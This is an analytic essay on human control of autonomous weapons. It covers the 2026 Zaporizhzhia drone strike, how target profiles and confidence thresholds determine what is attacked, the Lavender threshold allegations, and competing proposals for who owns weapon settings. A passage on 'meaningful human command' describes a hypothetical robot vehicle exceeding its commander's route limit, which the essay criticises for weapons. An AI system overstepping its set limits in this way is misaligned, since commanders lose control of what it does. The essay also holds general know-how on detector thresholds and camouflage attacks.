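# Human supervision and accountability for autonomous weapons: who should own their configuration and correction

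## What remains for people to decide when a weapon is unsupervised

An autonomous weapon, once people have activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some autonomous weapons have an operator who watches them and can break off an attack. Others are unsupervised, meaning nobody watches them and nobody could interrupt them. People still decide a good deal about an unsupervised weapon, both beforehand, when they choose its settings, and afterwards, when they find out what it did and change the settings or software for next time. The best-documented recent case is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

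### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that human operators programmed the drone, a small Molniya that resembles a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, the drone selected its exact target by itself, "most likely propane tanks", which it had been trained to recognise. Before reaching them, it hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men, aged 41 and 48 according to Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026). The Insider, which also worked from the Times article, reported that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

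Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and a forensic team examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city, and found no antennas. The drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It carried a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and that its maker, Nvidia, describes as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, though resellers stock it widely. The module was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images the drone used to navigate by visual landmarks. They could also read its code, from which they said they could tell what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

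This evidence varies in strength. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna, and many drones use a minicomputer only to keep tracking a target that a pilot has already picked. Together, the missing antenna and the minicomputer make it unlikely that a pilot chose the target. But the main evidence for target selection on board is the code, which outsiders know only through Ukrainian officials, who speak for one side in the war. Times reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Other coverage, such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), repeats the Times and adds no independent confirmation.

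The experts think the propane tanks were the most likely target, but they have not confirmed it. It is also unclear why Russia picked gas stations for these trials. There is no public account of who chose this station, who trained the recognition software, or who judged the drone fit to fly over a city.

When we talk about machines making decisions, we can overlook how much people decided in advance. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at gas station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If the drone that killed Bubynets had worked perfectly, it would have struck a civilian gas station, because people sent it to one. The fault seems to have been in its flying, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved her.

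### Configuring, supervising, correcting

A pilot with a radio link picks the target, watches the approach and adjusts when something goes wrong, all within a few minutes, but the Zaporizhzhia drone separated these tasks.

Configuration means all the settings people fix before use: the types of target, the score above which the weapon treats an object as a target, the area, the duration, the firing mode and the software version. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators seem to have entered the destination, while whoever trained the software had already fixed what the drone would attack there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Kramer's account suggests they may have selected only a place, with the category already set in training. If the operators could not change the category, it is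 hard to see how they could answer for it.

Nobody supervised the drone's flight, and nobody could have, because it had no antenna. An artillery shell cannot be supervised in flight either. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that weapons should carry AI, because a weapon that can check what lies ahead before it strikes is safer than a bomb that simply falls. The comparison is fair up to a point, but unlike a gunner, who decides where a shell should land, the drone's operators left the final choice of target open. They, or someone above them, also decided before launch that the drone would fly without a link. So even here, a person still has to decide whether to do without supervision.

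Correcting a fault means stopping the weapon, finding the cause, changing the settings or software, testing again and updating every copy in service. A drone that transmits nothing gives its makers no record of what went wrong, and in this case the best evidence was in Zaporizhzhia, held by Ukrainian investigators. Ukraine says the trials there had been going on since May, with drones arriving in waves. Unless the Russian developers learned of the collision some other way, the next wave may well have had the same weakness.

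### The reported test near Bakhmut

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an earlier incident, a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck Russian soldiers, with no human input in the final decision to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the death toll at two or more.

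The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. It became public only in June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that can select and engage targets without a person. According to Meduza, however, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no deaths reported so far. His statement makes Kokhanovskyy's claim more believable but does not prove that the 2024 test took place.

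If it did, the people involved had configured the swarm quite differently from the Russian drone. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said of the area they selected. Training limited the Zaporizhzhia attack to certain objects, but near Bakhmut, by his account, the boundary of the area almost entirely determined what would be attacked. Whoever drew it had to be sure that only enemy soldiers were inside and that this would still be true when the drones arrived. The reason for the lack of supervision also differed, since the Russian drone had no link and the Ukrainian swarm shut its link off.

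### Autonomy and the loop

The definition of an autonomous weapon that has spread furthest into public debate comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 version defines an operator as a person, so the definition still refers to a human. A larger change may be coming, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

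The directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends largely on the word "select", which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target, or a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. If an operator has picked the individual target or the specific group, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself the rest of the way. A drone set to attack propane tanks wherever it finds them is therefore autonomous. A drone sent after the propane tanks at one gas station is a harder case, because those tanks arguably form a specific group.

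Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes this looseness with an example. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and the definition does not settle whether that approval still lets the swarm hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. However the Zaporizhzhia drone is classified, though, nobody could have called it back.

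People also describe autonomy by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the American categories.

With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then continue using onboard vision if the radio signal failed.

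With a human on the loop, the weapon can carry out the whole attack, but an operator monitors it and can stop it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone this way.

When humans are out of the loop, a weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. An arguable example is Israel's Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters on its own since the early 1990s.

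Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when the company's Altius drone identifies a possible target, the operator still makes the final call. According to Just Security, the drone could be autonomous but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. Whether an operator makes the final decision can therefore be a setting, which somebody chooses and somebody else might later change. It can also be very hard for outsiders to establish whether an operator made that decision. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

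### Who knows what, and who can change it

The directive gives duties to the designers, testers, approving officials, commanders and operators involved with a weapon, from the writing of its code to a strike. For faults that appear in service, it makes the "owning Component", the part of the department that has the weapon, responsible for monitoring whether changes in the design or surroundings call for new tests. In the table, "maintainers" are the people who do the resulting repairs. The table shows a typical division of knowledge and power, but real programmes vary, and in a small drone workshop one person may hold several of these jobs.

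| Role | What this person can know | What this person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The code, the training data and the weak points found in development; little about any particular mission | Which objects the weapon can recognise, which settings users can reach, whether it has a link at all |
| Tester | How the weapon behaved in trials, and which conditions the trials left out | Usually nothing in the weapon itself; can report a failure and call for more trials |
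| Approving official | Test results, legal advice and the intended use, all second-hand | Whether the weapon enters service, and with what limits |
| Commander | The mission, the enemy and the civilians nearby; the software only through training and manuals | Whether, where and when to use the weapon, and against what |
| Operator | The condition of this one weapon and the settings loaded into it | The mission settings and the launch; after launch, nothing unless there is a link |
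| Maintainer | Fault reports, the software version on each copy and any surviving records | The software and settings for later missions, and whether a suspect copy flies again |

Nobody in the table has all the relevant information. The designer may know that the drone is poor at avoiding walls but not which street it will fly down, while the commander may know the street but not the drone's weakness. The pilot of a piloted drone can make up for some of this by looking through the camera and turning away. Nobody can do that with an unsupervised weapon, so the commander needs to know what the designer and tester know before launch. Afterward, what the wreckage reveals has to get back to the designer and tester, which is often harder. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons operating with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which hampers both after-action reviews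 and attempts to determine who was responsible.

### Responsibility, ownership and control

Arguments about such weapons often confuse responsibility, accountability, liability and ownership. A person is responsible for an outcome when others can fairly trace it to what that person did or neglected to do. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for damages, and the law of war determines whether anyone is liable for a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia. Ownership here means having both the authority to set or change something and the duty to answer for it, not holding legal property.

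People can be held accountable for a weapon's settings without owning them. For example, an army might require a launch crew to explain why a drone attacked a certain kind of object when the crew had no power to change the list of targets. The crew's explanation would not help much in fixing the list.

Meaningful human control, the best-known name for a minimum standard, means that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to be responsible for its use. How much is enough remains in dispute. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise, and US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of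 it. A commander could in principle make all of those decisions before launch.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds this unconvincing for drones that fly jammed and alone behind enemy lines. Nobody can verify what such a drone targeted, even after the strike, and he considers human control an illusion. The disagreement is largely about how well the people who configure a weapon can predict what it will encounter and how it will respond. If they can predict both closely, configuring the weapon may be enough control. Otherwise, somebody has accepted a risk on behalf of whoever is near the gas station, and it should be possible to identify who accepted it.

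Who should own the configuration of an unsupervised weapon, the decision to let it run without supervision, and its correction when it goes wrong?

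## How thresholds and other settings decide what is attacked

The people who configure an unsupervised weapon give it a description of a target rather than choosing the specific object it will hit, and it attacks whatever fits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that they therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. *Target profiles* (2019), by the British weapons campaign group Article 36, contrasts a gunner, who applies force to a "where and when", with an autonomous weapon, which applies it to a "what".

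### From a sensor reading to an attack

Suppose a crew sends out a camera drone to look for self-propelled howitzers, which are heavy guns on tracks. Before launch, the crew sets a threshold of 0.90, draws a box on the map, gives the drone 40 minutes and allows it one attack.

The camera picks up a dark shape beside a hedge. The software first locates the shape in the image (detection) and then identifies it (classification). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the same two stages for radar images. Classification produces a score for each of the software's categories, say 0.93 for a howitzer and 0.05 for a lorry. Because 0.93 is above the 0.90 threshold, the drone treats the shape as a howitzer. It then checks that the shape is inside the box, that the 40 minutes have not run out and that it still has its one attack, and dives if all three checks pass.

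The drone would have flown on if the threshold had been 0.95 or the boundary had stopped 100 metres short of the hedge. With the actual settings, it would attack a combine harvester that scored 0.93 just as it would a howitzer, and none of the checks covers whether somebody is standing next to the target.

Israel's Harpy works in a similar way but has an easier recognition problem. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the manufacturer's description to trace an attack. The Harpy flies to a set area, circles while it listens for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Before launch, people choose the target category, assemble the library and set how close a match must be. Recognition is easier because the emission the Harpy homes in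 on is also what makes the object a hostile radar. A weapon that identifies targets by appearance has to rely on indirect signs, such as the outline of a gun barrel, and Sari notes that its reliability depends on how well those signs correspond to what makes something a lawful target.

### What each setting does

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues found in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) that people could decide where, when and for how long every autonomous weapon in existence at the time operated, what types of target it could attack and under what conditions.

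The target profile is the sensor pattern or category of object that a weapon is set to attack. Landmines have the simplest profiles. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kilograms. Because the mines respond only to weight, and not to the people or vehicles they are intended for, a goat can set off an anti-personnel mine and a loaded cart can set off an anti-vehicle mine. Other weapons use heat, sound or radar signatures. The criteria that the American Patriot air-defence system uses to classify missiles are also a target profile.

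Narrow profiles miss real targets whose sensor readings don't fit, while crude ones include things nobody meant to attack. If a commander wants to destroy enemy armour but the weapon homes in on engine heat, the profile includes every car in the area. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to use coarse categories. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate civilian-trained models on military images. A model could score perfectly on that test without distinguishing a tank from a bus, so readers of an accuracy figure need to know what the categories were.

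A target profile can also be precise and still describe the wrong target. A higher threshold would only have raised the confidence the Zaporizhzhia drone needed to identify an object as a propane tank.

With the same software and sensor, raising the threshold of certainty generally reduces false positives, the objects wrongly classified as targets, but makes the weapon miss more real targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Sari counts this threshold among the choices people make before launch. Rafael says its SPICE-250 guided bomb learns the characteristics of its targets. Sari warns that if this means the bomb can adjust its own target profile or threshold, it is no longer clear that people set them. Article 36 would ban weapons that can change the conditions under which they attack.

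The permitted area limits where the weapon may search. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons memo for CCW* (2013) gives the example of the SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery shells, whose sensors search a pre-defined area for objects that match a profile. A well-chosen area can make up for a crude profile. For example, engine heat is a fairly reliable way to identify tanks in an area where nothing else has an engine. In the reported test near Bakhmut, the area was almost the only setting that mattered.

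The longer a weapon is allowed to search, the more objects it will examine. Suppose it watches a road that carries 100 civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly flags 0.2% of them as targets. On average it will flag one every five hours, so it will probably make several mistakes in a day, even if its software never changes. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, according to an analysis that Sari cites. Limits on time and area are also one way to stop a weapon that has gone wrong.

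A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a bad setting. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the extreme case of a faulty weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A drone with one warhead can attack only once, but ten of them can attack ten times, and if they share a configuration they may all make the same mistake.

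The firing mode determines what happens after the weapon finds a match and before it attacks, and so whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The robotic sentry guns that Boulanin and colleagues examined handed control to a person after detecting something. The mode can also determine what a weapon does when it cannot find its assigned target. Rafael lets users of its SPICE-250 bomb decide, through their own policy and rules of engagement, whether the bomb may then attack something else.

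### The same threshold in a field and in a town

Suppose an unsupervised weapon, or a group of them, searches open country and can attack everything it flags. Its sensors could detect 1,000 objects there, 20 of which are targets. Its users can choose between two thresholds. The loose one flags 95% of the targets and 2% of the other objects, while the strict one flags 80% of the targets and 0.2% of the other objects.

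The loose threshold catches 19 of the 20 targets. It also flags 2% of the other 980 objects, or about 20, so around half of the resulting attacks are mistakes. The strict threshold catches 16 targets but wrongly flags only about 2 other objects.

Suppose the same weapon, still on the strict threshold, is used in a town with 5 targets among 5,000 objects. It detects 4 of the 5 targets and also flags 0.2% of the other 4,995 objects, or about 10. Its error rates are the same as before, but about 10 of its 14 attacks are now mistakes.

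| Place and threshold | Targets attacked | Targets missed | False positives | Share of attacks that hit a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, loose | 19 | 1 | about 20 | about 49% |
| Open country, strict | 16 | 4 | about 2 | about 89% |
| Town, loose | about 5 | fewer than 1 | about 100 | about 5% |
| Town, strict | 4 | 1 | about 10 | about 29% |

The strict threshold flags 80% of targets and 0.2% of other objects, so a target is 400 times as likely to be flagged as any other object. Open country has 49 other objects for every target, which gives about 8 correct flags for every false one (400 to 49). In the town, there are 999 other objects for every target, so false flags outnumber correct ones by about five to two.

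This is easy to overlook when a weapon has done well in trials. A test report might accurately give 80% and 0.2%, but a commander can't work out from those figures alone how many of the attacks will be mistakes. That also depends on how many targets and how many other objects are in the area, which the commander has to estimate.

The estimate can go out of date within hours. If 18 of the 20 targets in open country drive away before the weapon arrives, it will flag fewer than 2 real targets and still flag about 2 other objects. The share of flagged objects that are real targets will have fallen from nearly nine in ten, when the commander approved the setting, to about half.

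A cap on attacks would not improve these odds. If the weapon in the town were a single drone that attacked the first thing it flagged, the chance of a mistake would still be about 70%, although the drone could make only one.

### Working out where to put the threshold

Judging whether the loose or the strict threshold is better requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. Let Cw be the harm from a wrongful attack, Cm the harm from missing a target, and p the probability that the object in view is a target.

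If the weapon attacks, there is a probability of 1 − p that the attack is wrongful, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. If it holds off, there is a probability of p that it has let a target go, so the expected cost is p × Cm. Attacking is the better choice only when

(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

If a wrongful attack is 9 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should attack only when the probability that the target is legitimate is above 0.90. If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.50. If missing the target is 4 times as bad as a wrongful attack, as it might be when a missile is about to hit a crowded ship, the threshold is 0.20.

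The rule also works backwards. Someone who sets a threshold of 0.80, and takes the score to be a true probability, has treated a wrongful attack as 4 times as bad as a missed target, even if they never thought about it that way. In open country, moving from the strict to the loose threshold gains 3 targets and adds about 18 wrongful attacks. That makes sense only if missing a target is at least about 6 times as bad as attacking the wrong thing. In the town, missing a target would have to be at least about 120 times as bad. Choosing between the thresholds is therefore a value judgement, even though an engineer can measure their error rates.

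The rule assumes that a correct attack does no harm, though a strike on a real howitzer can kill people nearby. It also measures dead civilians and surviving howitzers on one scale, which many people would refuse to do. I think they would be right to be uncomfortable, but any threshold implies a ratio between the two, even if nobody states it. The soldiers who set the threshold also have a reason to set it too low, because a missed howitzer may go on to shell them, while a wrongful attack kills strangers.

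The law does not set a numerical threshold either. Sari describes how widely national standards differ. Norway allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target, which under the rule would mean that the two errors are equally bad. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a misidentification poses. These correspond roughly to Cm and Cw, and both change from one mission to the next.

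### When the score is not a probability

The cost rule requires the true probability that an object is a target, but a weapon has only its classifier's score. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar conditions, calls a detector calibrated when its scores match the true probabilities, so that detections scoring 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Training does not guarantee calibration, because it adjusts the classifier to give the right label on the training images, and a classifier can get most labels right while its scores are much higher than its accuracy justifies.

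Even a calibrated score depends on the mix of objects in the images used to calibrate it. Suppose half of those objects were targets, and a score of 0.90 meant a 90% probability that an object was a target. In the town, where one object in a thousand is a target, the same score would mean a probability of less than 1%, even if targets and other objects looked just as they did in the images. A software update can also change what a score means, so a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next.

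Classifiers make more errors in new surroundings, partly because they learn unintended cues, such as the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested this by blanking out the vehicles in radar images of military and other vehicles, leaving only the ground around them. On MSTAR, a standard set of such images, the network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing, because it had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicles. On a larger set with 40 vehicle types, accuracy was 96.8% on the scenes used in training and 22.8% on new ones.

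Showing the network only the vehicle raised its accuracy in new scenes to just 30.8%, so the background cannot fully explain the poor result. Naming one of 40 types is harder than telling targets from everything else, and a weapon with that simpler task might lose less accuracy in new scenes. Still, a trial in familiar scenes could have made this network look nearly perfect.

Weather and darkness also affect the scores. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for detectors used in driving. For one detector, the gap rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Even the clear-weather gap is wide enough to make the cost rule useless with those scores. But detectors in the widely used YOLO family kept a small gap in every condition, so the gap depends heavily on the choice of model.

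These errors can also lead to fewer attacks. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers tuned a detector's thresholds on one set of road images and tested it on another. Most of its errors were missed objects. A weapon that behaved like this would often fail to attack, which is bad for the army using it but safer for bystanders. It would be unwise to rely on this pattern, because *Generalization Under Scrutiny* finds that detectors can become overconfident or underconfident in new conditions, sometimes depending on the object's type and size.

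Engineers can recalibrate the scores, but the usual methods need labelled examples from the new conditions. Those examples are hard to get for ground the enemy holds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also covers another experiment, in which recalibration made a detector's confidence more accurate in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

An enemy will also try to cause such errors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled pictures of military vehicles under branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage. The vehicles mostly remained easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. That matters where the T-90 and the Leopard 2, both in the test, fight on opposite sides. Camouflage designed to fool software can have a larger effect. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image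 Editing* (2026), it cut one detector's average precision from 99.5% to 38.2%.

### The Lavender reports

The best-known allegations about people changing a threshold were made in 2024 and concern Lavender, an Israeli targeting database that was used to advise people and was not a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024), which has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, says the Israeli tools it examined were not autonomous weapons, because a person separately decided on each attack and carried it out.

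In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers said that the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that officers decided how high a rating made someone a target. One senior officer described constant pressure to produce more targets and said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but he said the number kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar".

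The same officer said that the army also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, and that the system then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. In a weapon, that would be a fault in the target profile, and a stricter threshold might not fix it.

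The Israeli army denies this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The officers told +972 Magazine that the check on junior suspects often took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was male.

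Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecture makes it likely that an adjustable threshold existed, but the claim that officers lowered it on slow days rests on anonymous testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

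According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. On a list of 37,000, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The 90% was an average for everyone above the threshold at the time, so accuracy was probably lower for people just above it. It would have been lower still for anyone added by lowering the threshold, and the army would have needed a new sample to find out how many of them were militants.

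## The argument that experienced, answerable people must own the settings

If the officers' account of Lavender is right, people lowered a threshold because they were short of targets, and outsiders still cannot tell who had to answer for it. One response is to insist that a weapon's settings belong to a named person who understands them and who will suffer if they are badly wrong. The argument runs like this:

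1. Settings embody judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and to whom.
2. Making those judgements well takes knowledge of both the place and the machine.
3. An unsupervised weapon repeats a bad setting, with nobody there to notice.
4. People decide more carefully when they will have to answer for the result.
5. So the settings need an owner with experience, authority and personal exposure to the consequences.

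The cost rule for thresholds already supports the claim about harm. On repetition, a tired gunner may mistake a combine harvester for a howitzer once, but a whole batch of drones can make the same mistake.

The claim about answerability is weaker. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) separates accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, so a complete log of threshold changes would not be enough to establish accountability. But holding owners accountable improves their decisions only if the penalties reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose an army considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed target, so that the threshold should be 0.90. If either mistake hurts the owner's career equally, the owner has a personal reason to prefer 0.50, or an even lower threshold if nobody investigates attacks on strangers. Someone outside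 the owner's unit probably has to investigate those attacks.

### The mistake in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

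This is poor evidence that experience prevents mistakes. Ramos had elite troops, air support and working radios, and by his own account he still got it wrong. The reports he received all agreed, but they may not have been independent, since snipers who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to assume that any movement is the enemy. Someone configuring a weapon could make the same error if the intelligence about an area and the choice of target profile both rested on one false assumption.

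The story is better evidence for having an owner. Nobody had to work out afterwards who had made the decision. Ramos also remembers a panicked radio call, and an unsupervised weapon has no one nearby to make one. (Whether he could fairly have taken the blame for a machine he did not control is a separate problem.)

Ramos himself concludes that machines should inform live decisions but not make them, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from context. "AI computes; it does not judge", he writes. He concedes that software that flagged contradictions between reports might have changed the outcome in Khowst, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

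If he is right about the road, though, the ownership argument also has a problem, because an experienced officer who sets a threshold the night before cannot see the child either. In that situation, experience can only help the officer decide not to send the weapon. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which implies that no one would be good enough to own those weapons' settings.

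### Certifying the weapon

Others doubt that human judgement deserves this much protection. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired US Army general Eric Wesley and defence technology executive Aaron Poynton repeat a comparison made by a former head of Army Futures Command. A young soldier who could tell friend from foe on 80% of vehicle flash cards qualified as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks.

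The comparison is between a pass mark for people and a measured score for machines, and the tests may have differed. But a machine that really was better at telling tanks from lorries would save lives, and refusing it would be perverse. Even so, Wesley and Poynton want commanders to authorise the class of target, set the confidence and abort thresholds, and remain legally accountable. They would demand the most direct human review in populated areas and wherever a weapon selects people as targets.

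M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that a stressed operator with seconds to decide has only the illusion of control, and that people exercise meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She would therefore concentrate on certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and in what circumstances. The manufacturer and the armed force would certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people would in similar conditions. She would also end the indemnity that protects American weapon makers when their products cause accidents on the battlefield, so that they too would have something to lose.

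By her account, the Tomahawk cruise missile already passed this test against fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges, but weapons that used machine learning to find moving targets did not. She admitted that engineers did not know how to test those weapons for errors. The difficulty remains, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that because such systems are trained rather than programmed, nobody can reliably predict what they will do outside their training conditions.

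Certification could catch faults that no commander would see. It is less help in choosing a threshold for a particular place, because the same certified error rates can produce mostly correct attacks in open country and mostly mistaken ones in a town. A strict certifier could prohibit use in towns, but somebody would then have to decide whether the half-empty village in tomorrow's operation counts as a town. The ownership argument would give that decision to an experienced, answerable person.

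Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends Cummings's position on psychological grounds. Fear, anger, fatigue and haste distort decisions in combat, and experience may not help much. He cites a naval study in which experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. People who program and activate a weapon work before the fighting starts, when they have time to consult others and reason slowly. Heller also rejects the idea that the weapon decides whom to kill, since it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. He therefore relies on much the same people as the ownership argument does, but because of the timing of their decisions rather than their experience.

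Having time to think does not guarantee a good decision, as one of Cummings's own examples shows. In May 1999 an American aircraft sent to bomb a Yugoslav supply warehouse instead bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Teams usually plan such missions days or weeks ahead. The coordinates were wrong partly because of faulty maps, and the people reviewing them did not notice. The bomb was accurate, so better certification of the weapon would not have prevented the mistake.

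### Command and advance directives

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think the demand for control is misplaced because continuous supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and needs a radio link the enemy can jam. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate under mission command, the doctrine by which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of an order and leaves the method to the subordinate.

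Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an imaginary robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues present the outcome as a success.

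An ambulance should probably be free to exceed its set limits when circumstances change. A weapon with the same freedom could search beyond its permitted area if the target moved and the radio failed, and a commander's later approval could not undo a strike on the wrong house. An owner can answer for a limit only if the machine keeps to it. Unlike a machine, a human subordinate who oversteps an order can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues locate accountability in the whole military unit and its system of controls, which may suit an army's existing doctrine but makes it harder to say which person should answer for a particular setting.

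Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, used the same phrase earlier for something stricter. She based it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is meant for, the authorised missions and their parameters, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records to keep for later review. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

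The commander, lawyers, and experts in simulation, decision-making, technology and operations draft the directive together. They rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down systems that act too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that do almost nothing for days. Then a commander signs the directive. Devitt considers whether the team should share responsibility but prefers to bind a specific person, because a state's use of force is a political act that other countries need to be able to attribute and judge. However, she holds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision and cannot carry the moral responsibility for it.

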